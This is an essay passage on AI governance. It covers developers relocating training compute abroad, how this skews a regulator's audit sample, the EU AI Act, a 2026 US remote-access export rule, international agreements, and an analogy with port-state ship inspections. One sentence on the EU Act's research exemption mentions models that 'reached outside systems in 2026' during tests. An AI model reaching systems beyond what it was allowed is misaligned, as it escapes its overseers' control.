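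Developers differ in how easily they can move elsewhere. Google may find it harder than OpenAI and Anthropic because it owns its chips while they rent nearly all of theirs, though long contracts can also tie renters to a location. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Developers with a stockpile of chips at home also have less need to move. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, contrasts those two companies with DeepSeek, which had bought enough Nvidia chips before the latest export bans to keep training in China.

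These companies went abroad to get better chips, and nothing suggests that they were escaping safety rules or were less careful than those that stayed. Their moves are evidence that developers can relocate training quickly when they have a strong reason to, and that they may not wait for a rule to take effect. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity because they feared new American restrictions.

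### Who leaves

Suppose all 100 developers in the running example have their compute in one country, which imposes duties that cost each of them $40 million a year (all the figures here are invented). Leaving would cost a mobile developer $25 million a year and an anchored one $100 million, with one-off expenses spread over several years. Eight of the 80 safe developers and 10 of the 20 risky ones are mobile. Each mobile developer saves $15 million a year by leaving, so all 18 leave.

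| | Safe | Risky | Total | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 72 | 10 | 82 | 12.2% |
| Leave | 8 | 10 | 18 | 55.6% |
| All developers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |

The share of local developers that are risky falls from 20% to 12.2%, although no developer has become safer. A minister could truthfully say that the country's AI industry was safer than before the law. If the failure rates are still 1% and 5% and each failure causes a loss of $100 million, expected harm from local developers falls from $180 million a year to $122 million. The other $58 million now comes from developers abroad. If their failures harm people everywhere, as a stolen or misused model could, the total is still $180 million.

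Leaving is evidence of risk in this example, because half of risky developers leave and only a tenth of safe ones do. But the regulator can no longer audit the developers that leave. If it uses its 20 audits on a random sample of those that remain, it will find 2.4 risky ones on average, compared with 4 before.

A regulator that wants to keep every developer therefore can't impose a burden of more than $25 million a year for being in the country. The developer that can leave most cheaply determines this limit, even though 82 of the 100 developers would accept a burden four times as large.

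The regulator might still choose the heavier duties and accept some departures. Suppose the $40 million duties halve the failure rate of every developer subject to them. They would prevent $90 million of harm a year if every developer stayed, but only $61 million after the 18 leave. Lighter duties costing $24 million would keep every developer, but they would prevent more harm only if they cut failure rates by more than about 34%. That seems plausible if the cheapest precautions are also the most effective, as they often are in security. If precautions work only as a complete set, the heavier duties would be better despite the departures.

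I assumed that risky developers are more mobile than safe ones, and nobody has measured whether this is true.

One reason to expect risky developers to leave more often is that they have more to gain from avoiding auditors. But a careless start-up's founders and investors may tie it to one city, while a careful multinational already has offices and data centres in a dozen countries. If risky and careful developers left at the same rate, the local share of risky developers would stay at 20%.

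### When location misleads

A developer can also use location to look safer than it is. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, keeps 30,000 in a country with respected inspectors, and rents the rest elsewhere through subsidiaries. The inspectors could check every hour of work at the trusted site and still know nothing about the other 70% of its compute. Baker and colleagues treat this gap between declared and undeclared compute as a separate problem for verification.

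Opening a site in a trusted country is weak evidence that a developer is careful unless it also gives up the ability to do dangerous work elsewhere. An outsider should ask what share of the developer's worldwide compute is open to inspection, and whether the developer trains its most capable models on that compute.

Brundage suggests that it may help if the most dangerous AI work happens in jurisdictions with strong rule of law and transparency. He adds that physical location is different from legal jurisdiction, which matters a great deal for chips. The country where a chip is located can send inspectors into the building, cut off the power or seize the machine. The country where the developer is based can demand documents, fine the company and prosecute its managers. When a Chinese company trains a model on rented American chips in Malaysia, none of the three countries can easily see the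 whole operation, because Malaysia controls the building, China has authority over the company, and the United States claims a say over the chips through its export law.

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent computing power in third countries because the United States has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence inside its own borders. If so, a foreign developer that chose an American data centre would accept more scrutiny, which is some evidence that it has less to hide. But even a developer or government with nothing to hide may want chips at home because, as Brundage notes, it is hard to prove that a country will keep a promise of long-term access to cloud computing.

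### Ways to close the exits

| Remedy | Exit it closes | Exit it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by selling into a market | Moving abroad while keeping the customers | Giving up the market, or using a model only in-house | Some products may never reach that market |
| Counting affiliates and worldwide holdings | Dividing compute among subsidiaries and countries | Hiding who owns or uses the compute | Checks on customers, and disputes with other states |
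| Chip location checks | Moving chips secretly | Using chips remotely from another country | New hardware or software, and a risk of surveillance |
| Agreements between states | Moving to any member state | Moving to a non-member | Long negotiations, intrusive inspection and lost sovereignty |

The European Union uses the market trigger. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. A provider outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. The maximum fine for providers of these models is the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so booking sales in another country doesn't reduce it.

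In the running example, suppose a mobile developer that leaves and refuses the duties also loses access to the local market, which is worth $60 million a year to it. Leaving would then cost it $85 million (25 + 60), more than twice the $40 million burden. Moving but continuing to sell locally would cost $65 million (25 + 40), because the duties would still apply. The developer would no longer gain $15 million by leaving, and the regulator could raise the burden to $85 million before any of these developers left.

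This works only for developers that want to sell there. If 5 of the 10 mobile risky developers had no local customers, those 5 would still leave, and the local risky share would be 15.8% (15 of 95). A small country would have the same problem with nearly every developer, since few would lose much by leaving its market. Rules that apply once a model is on the market may also come too late. The EU Act largely exempts research and testing before that point, but the models that reached outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. A developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research might never put it on the market.

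A developer cannot look small by scattering its compute if the count is worldwide and includes what its affiliates own or rent. In November 2026 the United States adopted a rule that applies this idea to export control. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, and it adds up capacity across data centres that share work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule takes into account not only the direct customer but also the company for which that customer trains or provides models.

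The limit is low. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at the computing power of about 750 H100s, which would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

The United States can attempt this because it controls the supply of chips that foreign data centres want. The rule therefore reaches companies that are not based in the country and have no chips or customers there. But it identifies them by nationality and is meant to keep computing power from rivals. A safety regulator could trace ownership the same way, but would still need evidence of how careful each developer was.

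Exporters and data centres will have to do much of the work, because they must find out who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a data centre's refusal or inability to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority to impose the rule, because the department had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules and had supported a bill to give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it when the rule appeared.

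Other states may also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed entities, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) describes. According to Tan, China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, although American tariffs were part of the reason. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Tan adds that customer checks could lead data centres in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips, which would put them beyond the reach of American export law.

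Developers and suppliers also adapt to a rule's limits. An older American rule required a licence if a restricted company used more than 50% of a data centre's compute. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Nvidia told data centres to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers. The same article reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had asked about clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, so a rule for Southeast Asia alone might have moved the business elsewhere. The new rule is worldwide, but Tan had warned that sales inside the United States are not exports. A rule that depends on export licences may therefore leave Chinese companies free to rent from American data centres.

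It is too early to say how well the rule works. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Chip location checks would not help with ByteDance's arrangement, because they would correctly show that its rented chips were in Malaysia. A regulator would also need a record of who was using the chips. Malaysia may provide part of that record, since The Vanguard USA reports that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

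Rules based on location have a more basic weakness. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that advances in training models across many separate sites could make the location of any one site less informative.

### Agreements that leave fewer places to go

An agreement between states raises the minimum cost of leaving. Suppose moving to the cheapest haven would cost a developer $25 million, and moving to the next cheapest would cost $45 million. If the cheapest haven joined the agreement, every developer would stay and accept the $40 million burden, even if many countries had not joined. For an ordinary burden, an agreement only has to cover the places where moving would cost less than complying.

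A ban on the most advanced AI would need far wider membership because developers would have much more to gain by leaving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues argue that the ban must extend to all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. This proposal and Barnett's paper both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the danger of extinction great enough to justify such a halt.

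Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions to put pressure on other countries. They concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Host countries also have reasons to stay outside the agreement, since being a haven brings investment and jobs. Barnett thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to handle a few holdouts. He is more worried that states expecting a ban will stockpile chips beforehand, or that researchers will move to countries where nobody can monitor their work.

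### How ports inspect ships that can change flag

Shipping has dealt with relocation for decades. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is responsible for making sure it is safe, but an owner can usually register it in a country where the owner does no other business. More than 70% of the world's fleet by tonnage sails under a foreign flag. Registers earn fees from the ships they attract, so some have little reason to be strict.

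Ports respond by carrying out their own ship inspections. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany, European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate these inspections. Canada later joined. Since 2011, the authorities have chosen which ships to inspect using a risk profile, which uses the following points.

| Feature of the ship | Points |
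|---|---|
| It is a chemical tanker, gas carrier, oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| It is more than 12 years old | 1 |
| Its flag has a poor detention record | 1 or 2, depending on how poor |
| The private body that certifies it for the flag state has a poor record | 1 |
| The company that manages it has a poor record | 2 |
| Inspectors have detained it at least twice in the past 36 months | 1 |

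A ship with 5 or more points is high-risk and becomes due for inspection every 5 to 6 months. A ship is low-risk only if it does well on every measure of its flag, certifier, company and own record, and it becomes due every 24 to 36 months. All other ships are standard-risk and become due every 10 to 12 months. The type of ship mostly reflects how much damage an accident would do, while the records of the ship and its company are closer to evidence of care.

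The memorandum rates each flag from its inspections over three years, provided there are at least 30. It allows for chance by comparing the number of detentions with two limits:

limit = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

N is the number of inspections, and 7% is the memorandum's benchmark detention rate. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 2.3 and 11.7. A flag with 2 or fewer detentions goes on the white list, one with 12 or more goes on the black list, and the rest are grey. Only black-listed flags add points.

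Changing flag can still help a ship. A 15-year-old oil tanker with one of the worst flags and an otherwise clean record has 5 points: 2 for its type, 1 for its age and 2 for its flag. If it moves to a white-listed flag, its score drops to 3 and the usual wait between inspections roughly doubles, though the ship is the same. But if its company has a poor record, the same move lowers its score from 7 to 5, so it remains high-risk. The company's record covers its whole fleet, whatever flags the ships fly. Each ship also has a permanent identification number, so its detentions stay on its record when it changes flag. Counting affiliates and tracking individual chips would serve the same purposes for AI.

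Since the pandemic, the authorities have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained about 4% of the ships, or some 700. A detained ship can't leave until its owner has repaired the dangerous faults, and every idle day costs money. If inspectors detain a ship with a black-listed flag more than twice in 36 months, it also loses access to the region's ports for at least three months. The authorities inspect low-risk ships too, though less often, so they can check whether the profile still distinguishes good ships from bad ones.

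Shipowners can change flags quickly. After Western governments recently restricted trade in Russian oil, dozens of tankers moved to registers with little experience of such ships, including Gabon's, and some sailed under flags they had no right to use. This is good evidence that a legal seat is easy to move, but weaker evidence about port inspection. These owners were avoiding sanctions, and many of their ships had already stopped calling at European ports, so inspectors there had little power over them.

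That limit is much more serious for AI. A ship has to dock to deliver its cargo, and an inspector can then examine the ship, its crew and its records and stop it from leaving. But a model can serve customers in a country from chips on another continent. That country's regulator can send the model test questions or order local companies to stop using it, but it can't inspect the place where the developer trained the model or check who is able to steal it. It's even harder to stop people from using a copy they have already downloaded.

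Ship inspectors also have international conventions on what a safe ship must have, and thousands of results a year to correct their scores with. An AI regulator would have a few dozen developers and no comparable standard. It could copy the identification number and the company record fairly soon. To get anything like a port inspection, it would have to require developers to admit inspectors to their sites abroad as a condition of access to its market, and the countries hosting those sites would have to agree.
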